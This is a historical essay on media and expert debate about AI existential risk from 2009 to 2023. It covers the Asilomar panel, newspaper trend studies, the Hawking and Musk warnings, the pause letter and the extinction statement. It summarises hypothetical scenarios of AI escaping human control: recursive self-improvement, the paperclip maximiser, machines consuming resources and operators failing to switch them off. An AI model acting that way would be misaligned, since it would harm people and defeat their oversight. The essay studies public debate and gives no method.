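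The panel consisted of 25 AI experts, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. They split into three groups to study the pace of progress and the loss of human control, near-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses, and law and ethics. After several months of emails and calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They chose the Asilomar conference centre in California partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safeguards for genetic engineering.

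In the interim report of the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They thought the public, futurists and science-fiction writers focused too much on radical outcomes. The panel's group on control suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel also wanted more research on checking how complex systems would behave. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could estimate how likely its various kinds were.

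The interim report recommends sharing the reasons for this comfort but hardly gives any. It comes closest when it contrasts AI with biology in 1975. The biologists had been dealing with a sudden new power, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Such progress was a reason to think superintelligence was far off, but gave little reason to think people could control it. Nor did this reason hold for long. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear, thanks to an advance in neural networks that the field had not anticipated.

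The 2009 panel was not unanimous. In his blog post *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that one member, David McAllester, told him the singularity would definitely happen eventually and might come within a couple of decades. McAllester expected first computers that people could easily talk to, and then a computer that repeatedly improved itself. Fortnow disagreed because he thought people are more than computers.

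### "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man"

Panel members presented their conclusions at an AI conference in California on 15 July 2009. Ten days later, before the interim report came out, The New York Times published Markoff's account, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). It began with a robot that could plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody could stop and drones that came close to killing on their own. The caption under a picture of the robot read, "Servant now, master later?" The story then described scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI and were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control.

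Further down, readers learned that the researchers had "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. They worried about jobs, autonomous weapons, and criminals who might imitate a human voice or mine the data on people's phones. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, for example about the amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture. He had felt that AAAI would eventually have to make a statement because people had become so vocal about their worries.

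The panel wanted to calm people about superintelligence, but the headline was that scientists feared it. The article was fair if read to the end, though its headline and opening presented loss of control as the problem, and most newspaper readers see more headlines than final paragraphs. Horvitz himself had supplied some of the drama by suggesting that certain research might need a high-security laboratory. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought the front-page story read a bit like bad science fiction.

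The panel's influence outlasted the story. Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel grew into a century-long programme of studies at Stanford.

### "Terminator studies" at Cambridge

In 2012 Rees, who had placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the fringe, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to Nerlich, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies", after the films in which a military computer turns against humanity.

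The nickname covered at most one of the centre's four main subjects. The others were climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. When the Sunday Times quoted Rees that November, he spoke about pressure on the environment, and about pandemics and failing computer networks in a closely connected world, but did not mention robots.

Kasperson and colleagues expected symbols such as the mushroom cloud to amplify alarm. A film villain such as the Terminator may reduce it, because it reminds people of Arnold Schwarzenegger rather than a real event like Hiroshima. Still, the involvement of an Astronomer Royal and a Cambridge professor made the centre hard to dismiss entirely, and Nerlich credits it with putting existential risk "on the media map" in Britain. The centre dominated British discussion of the subject for some time afterwards. The Terminator joke may even have helped by giving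 editors a reason to run the story.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

These memorable episodes may not be typical of the coverage. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and the same Eric Horvitz, measured ordinary coverage. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 3 million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016 and extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000 paragraphs.

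Three paid online workers read each paragraph. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, on five-point scales, then chose from a list any hopes and fears they found in it. The hopes included better healthcare and teaching, and the fears included lost jobs, military uses and "loss of control". The examples given for loss of control were Skynet (the computer in the Terminator films) and the film *Ex Machina*.

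The newspaper's AI coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, by about two or three to one, so the frightening headlines of the period were not typical of what most of its readers saw. The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control nevertheless more than tripled from the 1980s to the last years of the study. Both can be true because an article that is optimistic about medical diagnosis might still include a paragraph about runaway machines.

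The result about fear is based on few examples. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figures for the 1980s must come from a handful of paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz also had to decide how many workers needed to tick a fear before it counted. They tested this on one category, military uses, by checking the ticked paragraphs themselves:

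| Votes required | Ticked paragraphs that really voiced the concern | Genuine cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The researchers counted a paragraph if at least one worker had ticked it, because they had few examples and a stricter rule would have lost 41 percent of them. The 100 percent in the first row is true by definition, since they looked for genuine cases only among the paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. If workers were as unreliable about loss of control as about military uses, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Those mistakes would not create a trend if they were spread evenly over the years, but nobody checked whether they were.

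Another drawback of counting by paragraph is that an article needed only one fearful paragraph to count as voicing the fear. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the growing fear with the "impressed and alarmed" passage from the 2009 story about Horvitz's own panel. That story counted, although it also reported that the researchers generally discounted superintelligence.

The choice of newspaper is another limitation. Fast and Horvitz used the New York Times as a stand-in for public opinion because they knew of no other collection that went back so far, but its readers don't represent the public and, as Entman cautioned, may not share the fears it prints. As a check, the researchers trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large discussion site. Talk of losing control rose there as well. This gives the finding some support, though Reddit's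 users don't represent the population either, and many of them read the news, so their posts may reflect press coverage.

The study found that AI coverage of every kind climbed steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz mention that new successes with neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar came before the climb. Neither is a convincing cause by itself. Burden and colleagues date the neural-network revolution to 2012, which is too late to have started the climb, and a single newspaper story could hardly have sustained it for six years. Horvitz had organised the Asilomar meeting and might have been tempted to credit it, but he and Fast wrote that the cause was "unclear".

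## 2014 to 2018: Hawking, Musk and the question of who counts as an expert

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates each warned that machines might outgrow human control. Unlike Bill Joy, who had been famous among programmers, they were known to nearly everyone, and reporters quoted them even when they had only mentioned AI in answer to a question. None of them did AI research, and many researchers who did were annoyed. Much of the argument over the next few years was about whose opinion counted.

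### Nine months of warnings

On 1 May 2014, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion article by four scientists prompted by *Transcendence*, a new Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and they repeated Good's argument that such a machine could keep improving its own design. They argued that AI's effect depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. They thought the world was preparing for AI roughly as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had just promised to leave the lights on. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI, and the University of Cambridge (2014) accurately described the article as a call for more research.

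That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the case at book length. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips uses up its raw materials and then turns to any other atoms within reach, including those in people. Bostrom wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Headline writers were less careful. The news site Vox used the unconditional headline *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all* (Czapala, 2014), as copied out by a member of an electronics forum. Slate ran an extract as "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", according to a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014). The book became a New York Times bestseller, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge.

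Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, an audience member asked him about AI at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. Live Science's report from the event, *Elon Musk* (2014), quotes his answer at length. Musk said that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to think governments should oversee it. He compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He became so absorbed in the subject that the next questioner had to repeat her question.

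Live Science's headline called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", omitting Musk's qualifiers "guess" and "probably". Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, and The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* used the demon comparison in their headlines. None of the three headlines mentioned government oversight, Musk's only proposal. The Daily Dot's writer ended the article by telling readers to fetch their hooded robes and cursed amulets.

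Hawking gave his warning on 2 December, after the BBC asked him about a new system that predicted which word he wanted to type next. He answered that primitive forms of AI had been very useful, but that "full" AI could redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* kept the "could" in its headline and mentioned the useful kind of AI in its text, so it reported his views better than most coverage did. For balance it quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, among those who were "less pessimistic". Carpenter was betting on a good outcome, but he also expected full AI within a few decades and said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them, so his comments did little to rebut Hawking. In AFP's *Hawking warns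 AI could spell end of human race* (2014), the reporter added a comparison with the Terminator films.

Gates joined in on 28 January 2015, when someone asked him in a question-and-answer session on Reddit how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. He wrote that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that "a few decades after that" they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He added that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. The BBC presented this as insistence in *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat*, which it illustrated with stills from three films about robots. Quartz reported in the full headline of *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that he called AI "scary", a word that does not appear in his answer.

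### The coauthor nobody mentioned

Hawking co-wrote the Independent article with the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook and had been thinking about the control problem. He was the only one of the four with contributory expertise in AI, so his name was the most useful to readers deciding whether to take the warning seriously.

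The Independent named only Hawking in its headline and picture caption. The subheading mentioned "a group of leading scientists", and Russell appeared in the author note at the end. The trade magazine Electronic Design described him as a coauthor in its report, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. By October The Daily Dot was calling the article Hawking's "essay". Wei had quoted a nearly identical version, with all four names, in *We should take Skynet seriously* on a personal blog in April, before the article appeared in May.

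Editors picked Hawking because readers would recognise him. A headline has room for about one name, and "Berkeley professor worried about AI" would have attracted far fewer readers. Hawking had written a bestseller, and his illness and synthetic voice were widely known. He told the BBC that the voice had become his trademark. Scientific prestige does not explain the choice, because Wilczek had a Nobel Prize and Hawking did not. Editors looking for the highest honour, as Kasperson and colleagues might have predicted, would have picked Wilczek.

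Fame helped the argument reach people. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), an academic was glad that someone as prominent as Hawking had raised the issue. But some journalists treated fame, or general cleverness, as if it were knowledge of AI. In *Bill Gates Also Worries Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Mack (2015) told Forbes readers that Gates's opinion seemed worth considering because he was an "all-around smart guy", and called Hawking a "fellow brainiac".

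The three men differed in how much they knew about AI. Gates had spent his career in software and wrote that he would probably have become an AI researcher if Microsoft had failed. Musk had invested in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain, and said he did so to keep an eye on the field. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, later Musk's best-known opponent on the subject, had invested in the same company. Hawking had no such connection, but his answer to the BBC summarized an article he had signed with Russell. Most readers could not have known that because the newspapers had left Russell out, which made it easy to say that no real AI researcher was worried.

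### What happened on Twitter

The Brazilian researchers Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman studied the effect of these statements using Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They applied the theory of social amplification of risk to find when people began to associate AI with danger in significant numbers, and what kind of danger they had in mind. People mostly had existential risk in mind, and this view became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Automated systems had already caused some expensive accidents, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, but Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements had done more than any actual disaster to shape how people saw the risk.

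The dates are quite consistent with the famous speakers having had an influence. Musk's warning that AI was "summoning the demon" and Hawking's BBC interview both came in the last quarter of 2014, while the Independent article and Bostrom's book had come out months earlier.

The study shows when the idea took off, but it is weaker evidence about causes. Neri and Cozman noted that they had not analysed who passed the message to whom, which would be needed to show how it spread, and they left the role of media accounts to later research. Gates's remarks, an open letter on AI research and the British release of the film *Ex Machina* all came in January 2015, and two more robot films followed that spring. Any of these could have produced posts about killer machines. "Experts" is also a generous word for the people behind the change, since it has to include Musk and Hawking. Someone who doesn't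 consider them experts could accept all of Neri and Cozman's data and conclude that celebrities had caused the alarm.

Existential risk dominated discussion of AI's dangers, but not necessarily discussion of AI as a whole. *Tweeting AI* (2018), another analysis of Twitter, found that posts on AI were more positive than usual for the site, and that ordinary users were more positive than experts. Fast and Horvitz had found much the same mixture of optimism and concern in the New York Times. Twitter's users are not a representative sample of the public either. One way around this is to combine posts from the site with questionnaires, as *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) did.

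### The case against the famous outsiders

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told the news site TechCrunch in 2017 that Hawking, Martin Rees and others who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI. People who did, he said, knew how hard it was to get anything to the point where it could be sold.

This is more than professional pride, because outsiders can easily overestimate what a machine can do. It is reasonable to assume that a person who plays chess or Go superbly can also hold a conversation and cross a road. Brooks argued that people wrongly make the same assumption about machines. The builder of a Go program knows that it can only play Go and would fail on a board of a different size. A physicist who reads about its victory in the newspaper knows only that it won, which leads to the false certainty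 that Collins and Evans expected of outsiders.

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quoted Ng in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, along with most of the other objections people were making at the time. Eric Schmidt of Google suggested that people would notice a machine taking over and switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the pessimists were projecting an alpha male's psychology onto a machine that need not want to dominate anyone.

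Shermer's first argument came from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering. Winfield wrote that for disaster to strike, people must build an AI equal to a human, the AI must come to understand fully how it works, it must make itself superintelligent, it must start consuming resources, and people must fail to pull the plug. If each step has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 percent, but at 90 percent a step it is 59 percent. Not all the steps are necessary, either, because a machine that engineers had made very capable could be dangerous without ever having redesigned itself. So counting the steps does not show that the risk is small. Winfield was right, though, that the word "could" left out many steps, and headline writers who changed it to "will" gave no hint of them.

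Inverse reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, cited an eighth-grade science test as evidence that the machines of the time were weak. No AI team had scored above 60 percent on it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, reported that most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed expected machines as smart as humans to take at least 50 more years. He thought that people already working on safety would have the safeguards ready by then.

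The critics also thought the warnings did harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual "Luddite Award" to people it regards as enemies of progress. In December 2015 it nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, naming Musk and Hawking (ITIF, 2015). The alarmists won the public vote with 27 percent, ahead of nine other nominees. Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, conceded that neither man was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk (ITIF, 2016). But he argued that talk of demons frightens politicians and the public, who may then cut support for research that would raise wages and productivity.

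The award was a publicity stunt, decided by a vote open to anyone. It attracted some mockery, notably from ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post for the computing profession that called the idea "dumb". The post also recalled that the previous winners were a group of states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, so the award had defended Musk's company less than a year before it denounced him. Still, there was some precedent for Atkinson's worry. Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, wrote in 2013 that hype had killed the field four times in five decades.

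Others were more concerned about losing attention than money. In a 2017 policy paper, the law professor Ryan Calo argued that too much attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from more immediate harms. Calo was also one of the expert witnesses on a BBC radio programme whose blurb, reproduced in his *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, cited "serious scientists like Stephen Hawking".

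### Which researchers, and what they had said

Reporters looking for an opposing view often asked Ng or LeCun. Popular Science ran one such piece under the headline "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", and its writer stated that "genuine" researchers were not worried about superintelligence. In May 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered these articles in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He listed ten living researchers who expected superhuman machines, thought them very dangerous, or both. They included Russell; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it); David McAllester, the dissenter from the 2009 panel; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg and his fellow founders had signed the open letter of January 2015 and had made an ethics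 board a condition of selling their company to Google.

The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, which Popular Science could easily have checked by calling Berkeley. It cannot show how many were worried, because Alexander chose the names for their views. The ten also held different opinions. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected robots to replace people and looked forward to it.

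Alexander made the better point that sceptics could also favour precautions. LeCun had called the singularity so distant that people could write science fiction about it. Asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz, by then head of Microsoft's main research laboratory, was even more useful to headline writers, because he worked at the company Gates had founded. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* set the two against each other, and so did the BBC. Horvitz had said that he "fundamentally" did not think people would lose control, but he had also told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify work on the problem even if the chance was small. He and Gates, who had called for concern, did disagree about how likely the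 danger was, but anyone who saw only the headlines would have thought that only Gates wanted action.

In September 2016 Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He based it on a survey sent to 193 fellows of AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, and 80 replied. They answered one question, given in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, about when people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

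That question did not mention a threat. Etzioni based his headline on the assumption that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon and therefore not a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that someone can think a danger is decades away and still think it serious, as people do with climate change. They pointed out that the same figures would have supported a headline saying that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. "Inevitable" is also an overstatement, but 75 percent did expect it. Bostrom had asked about bad outcomes in his own survey of leading researchers, and many respondents gave them a substantial chance.

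Russell and Dafoe were clearly right about the survey, and Etzioni's reply did not defend his inference from it. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His data do show that hardly any of the researchers surveyed thought superintelligence was near, which readers of headlines like "You Should Be Terrified" might not have guessed.

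### What building AI teaches

Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), doubted that it would settle much if most AI researchers were unworried. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he wrote that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems but not at long-term forecasting, where their record is mixed at best. He told readers to distrust confident claims that human-level machines were near as much as confident claims that they were far away.

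The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), writing that someone who knows everything about cement does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. He added that AI researchers' careers, funding and stock options depend on the work continuing, and compared the researchers to tobacco companies. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, said something similar about his own profession in FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*: "You cannot leave this to the roboticists. We are an arrogant crew."

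Yampolskiy's proposal has its own flaw. If only AI safety researchers count as experts on AI safety, nearly all the experts will be worried, because people who are not worried rarely take up the subject. This resembles Goldman's example of a guru and his followers. The argument about interests also applies to safety researchers, since their funding depends on there being a danger.

It seems better to judge expertise by what each kind of work teaches. People who build AI learn what current systems can't do, and Ng and Brooks were far better guides to that than Hawking. They learn less about how fast the systems will improve. Etzioni's science test did not last long as evidence that superintelligent AI was far off, because in 2019 a program from his own institute scored over 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade exam. Builders learn least about whether a machine much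 more capable than its makers would let them correct it, which nobody had been able to observe. On that question, the quality of an argument matters more than the job of the person making it. Schmidt's off switch, for example, addresses a machine that attacks openly, but not Wiener's point that operators may notice too late.

Several prominent sceptics would also have failed the test they set for Hawking, since Shermer, Pinker and Don Howard, a philosopher of science at Notre Dame, did not build AI. In *Apocalyptomania*, Howard argued that technological forecasts have a very poor record and that companies would go on making specialised AI because customers want it. His point about forecasts is fair, but he credited Microsoft with the DeepMind AI that beat champions at Go, and he wrote that nobody was trying to build a general AI, which was DeepMind's declared aim. An AI researcher would have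 caught both mistakes. Few newspapers that questioned what a cosmologist could know about AI also questioned what a psychologist who dismissed the warnings could know about it.

### From the headlines to government reports

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of press statements made between 2014 and 2018 by "expanding experts", whose knowledge of AI Galanos called "questionable". The study traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended bringing them into policymaking.

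Galanos's chronology is convincing, and the headlines of those nine months do show expanding expertise. The claim that AI experts were absent is harder to accept as stated, because Russell co-wrote the first article in the sequence, and by 2015 the press was regularly quoting Ng, LeCun and Horvitz as the opposition. Galanos's description fits the headlines better than the articles underneath them. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos also described AI researchers as divided among themselves, so a minister who wanted to hear from "the AI experts" would still have had to choose which ones. Those who programmed machines with explicit symbols and rules remembered the "AI winters", when funding had dried up, and often criticised talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks had for years avoided calling their work AI.

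Government officials took up the subject of the warnings but did not adopt their conclusion. A White House report on the future of AI, published in October 2016, judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. Etzioni wrote a few weeks later that the report had allayed some of his worry about the media. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics in February 2017 that mentioned the possibility of AI surpassing human intellect in the long term, but it was mainly about matters such as who pays when a robot injures someone. Committees of both houses of the British Parliament also published reports on AI, in 2016 and 2018. Governments would probably have written most of these documents without the warnings, given how much companies were investing and how many jobs seemed to be at stake, but Hawking and Musk may well be the reason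 the documents discussed superintelligence.

*The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017), a web page on AI ethics, cites a January 2017 report on the website Motherboard that elite scientists had told the Pentagon AI would not threaten humanity.

That July, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people, and that by then it would be too late to regulate. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* collected the replies. Etzioni said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Walsh called Musk alarmist but agreed that governments should start regulating at once, beginning with the biased algorithms and weapons that used existing "stupid AI". The futurist Martin Ford thought Musk's fears were legitimate but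 decades early, and opposed restrictions because he believed the United States must not fall behind China. Ford's concern about China had the most support in Washington. In March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a bill to create a national security commission on AI.

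## 2019 to 2023: prize-winning AI researchers join the warnings

In 2019 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) traces their nickname, the "godfathers" of AI, to that prize. By 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun called the idea preposterous. Critics had answered Hawking and Musk by pointing out that neither did AI research, but Hinton and LeCun, who disagreed about the danger, both did.

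### The years before ChatGPT

Between 2018 and the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument continued mostly in books and magazines. Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping superintelligent machines under control. IEEE Spectrum ran *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on one of the book's chapters.

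LeCun (2019) took the other side in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because humans evolved with both. Their counterexample was orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. They also argued that machines have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence will serve whatever goals people give them. This is a good answer to the Terminator films but, like Samuel's reply in 1960, a weaker answer to Wiener, who warned that people might give machines the wrong goals.

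Newspapers still treated the subject as a specialist one. Nerlich quotes an April 2020 Guardian article that described the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had just published a book on existential risk, as "one of a tiny number of academics" in the field. In September 2022 Martin Rees told The Sunday Telegraph that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

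Coverage of AI then grew quickly. In their collection of British headlines, Roe and Perkins counted 38 in January 2023, 133 in February and 195 in May. The steepest rise came before any of that year's famous warnings, so the warnings cannot have started it. The chatbots that Microsoft and Google announced in February probably did. The study's "impending danger" group also includes a Daily Mail headline about robots taking a quarter of jobs, so its 37 percent share of the headlines does not measure how often newspapers mentioned extinction.

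### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on existential risks, and its president, Max Tegmark, was one of Hawking's coauthors in 2014. The institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

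The letter's argument rested on four questions: whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether they should automate all the jobs, whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two are about anything like superintelligence, so someone worried about fake news and someone worried about extinction could both find a reason to sign.

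In 2023, much of the press was still choosing which signatories to feature as it had in 2014. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that the open letter had more than 1,100 signatories, and named Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak first. IoT World Today put the same two in its headline, *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*. Bengio had also signed, and he and Russell had advised the Future of Life Institute's staff on the text. Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, put him in its own headline.

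In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that someone had shared the letter online too early and that people had maliciously added false names. The number of signatures is also uncertain. The institute's page shows 31,810, but two MIT students who studied the letter that May put the number above 50,000.

### What the signatories thought

The students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, wanted to know why people had signed the letter. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publishing it, but reporters had taken little interest in anyone except Musk and Tegmark. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They added nearly every early signatory from MIT, because an email from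 an MIT address was sure to reach them. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

Almost none of these people had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that on average it matched his beliefs.

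Most of them signed the letter to get attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies an excuse to be cautious when none of them could risk slowing down alone. Alan Winfield, the engineer whose five steps to disaster Shermer had used against the warnings, wanted regulators to act. He signed because he thought releasing products that nobody understood was "just bad engineering".

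The signatories worried mostly about present problems: convincing falsehoods, fraud, lost jobs, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Vardi said that doomsday was "not upon us". Exceptions included the programmer James Koppel, who thought people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humanity. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton's co-author on the reinforcement learning textbook, repeated Wiener's warning about giving machines the wrong goal. Many of the others also feared that developers neither understood nor controlled their systems, but did not conclude that this would end in extinction.

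Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not envision an apocalypse, but give no count. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain their views than those who fully agreed. The interviews therefore cannot show what share of all signatories feared extinction.

They do show that a signature on a long letter means the signer thought the letter worth supporting, but is poor evidence of agreement with any particular sentence in it. It would have been wrong for a newspaper to report, based on this letter, that a thousand experts feared extinction, or for a critic to dismiss all thousand as believers in doomsday. Unlike the followers of Goldman's guru, the signatories had thought for themselves, but their views differed so much that counting them together was misleading. The institute itself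 said that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent".

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May, The New York Times reported that Hinton had resigned from Google. Metz (2023) explained in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* that Hinton had not signed the pause letter and had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. In 2014 editors had used Hawking's name because it was widely known, but few newspaper readers had heard of Hinton, who would not win his Nobel Prize until the following year. The headline used his nickname instead, which showed readers why his opinion mattered.

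Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* summarised Hinton's fears. In the near future, people might be unable to tell fake images from real ones. Later, AI might eliminate jobs and even humanity itself, if it learned to write and run its own code. He no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

His change of mind made him more persuasive, because he was giving up a comfortable opinion about his own life's work. But he was also admitting that he, a leading expert on neural networks, had misjudged how fast they would improve. His new forecast relied on the same expertise as the old one, though he now had better evidence.

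Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations "in conscience" among alarming events, but Hinton tried not to cast suspicion on Google. He complained on Twitter that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google, and said he had left to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted responsibly, as the newsletter item *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reported. He also gave up less than most people who resign on principle, because he was 75 and the job was part-time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

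### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Barto and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

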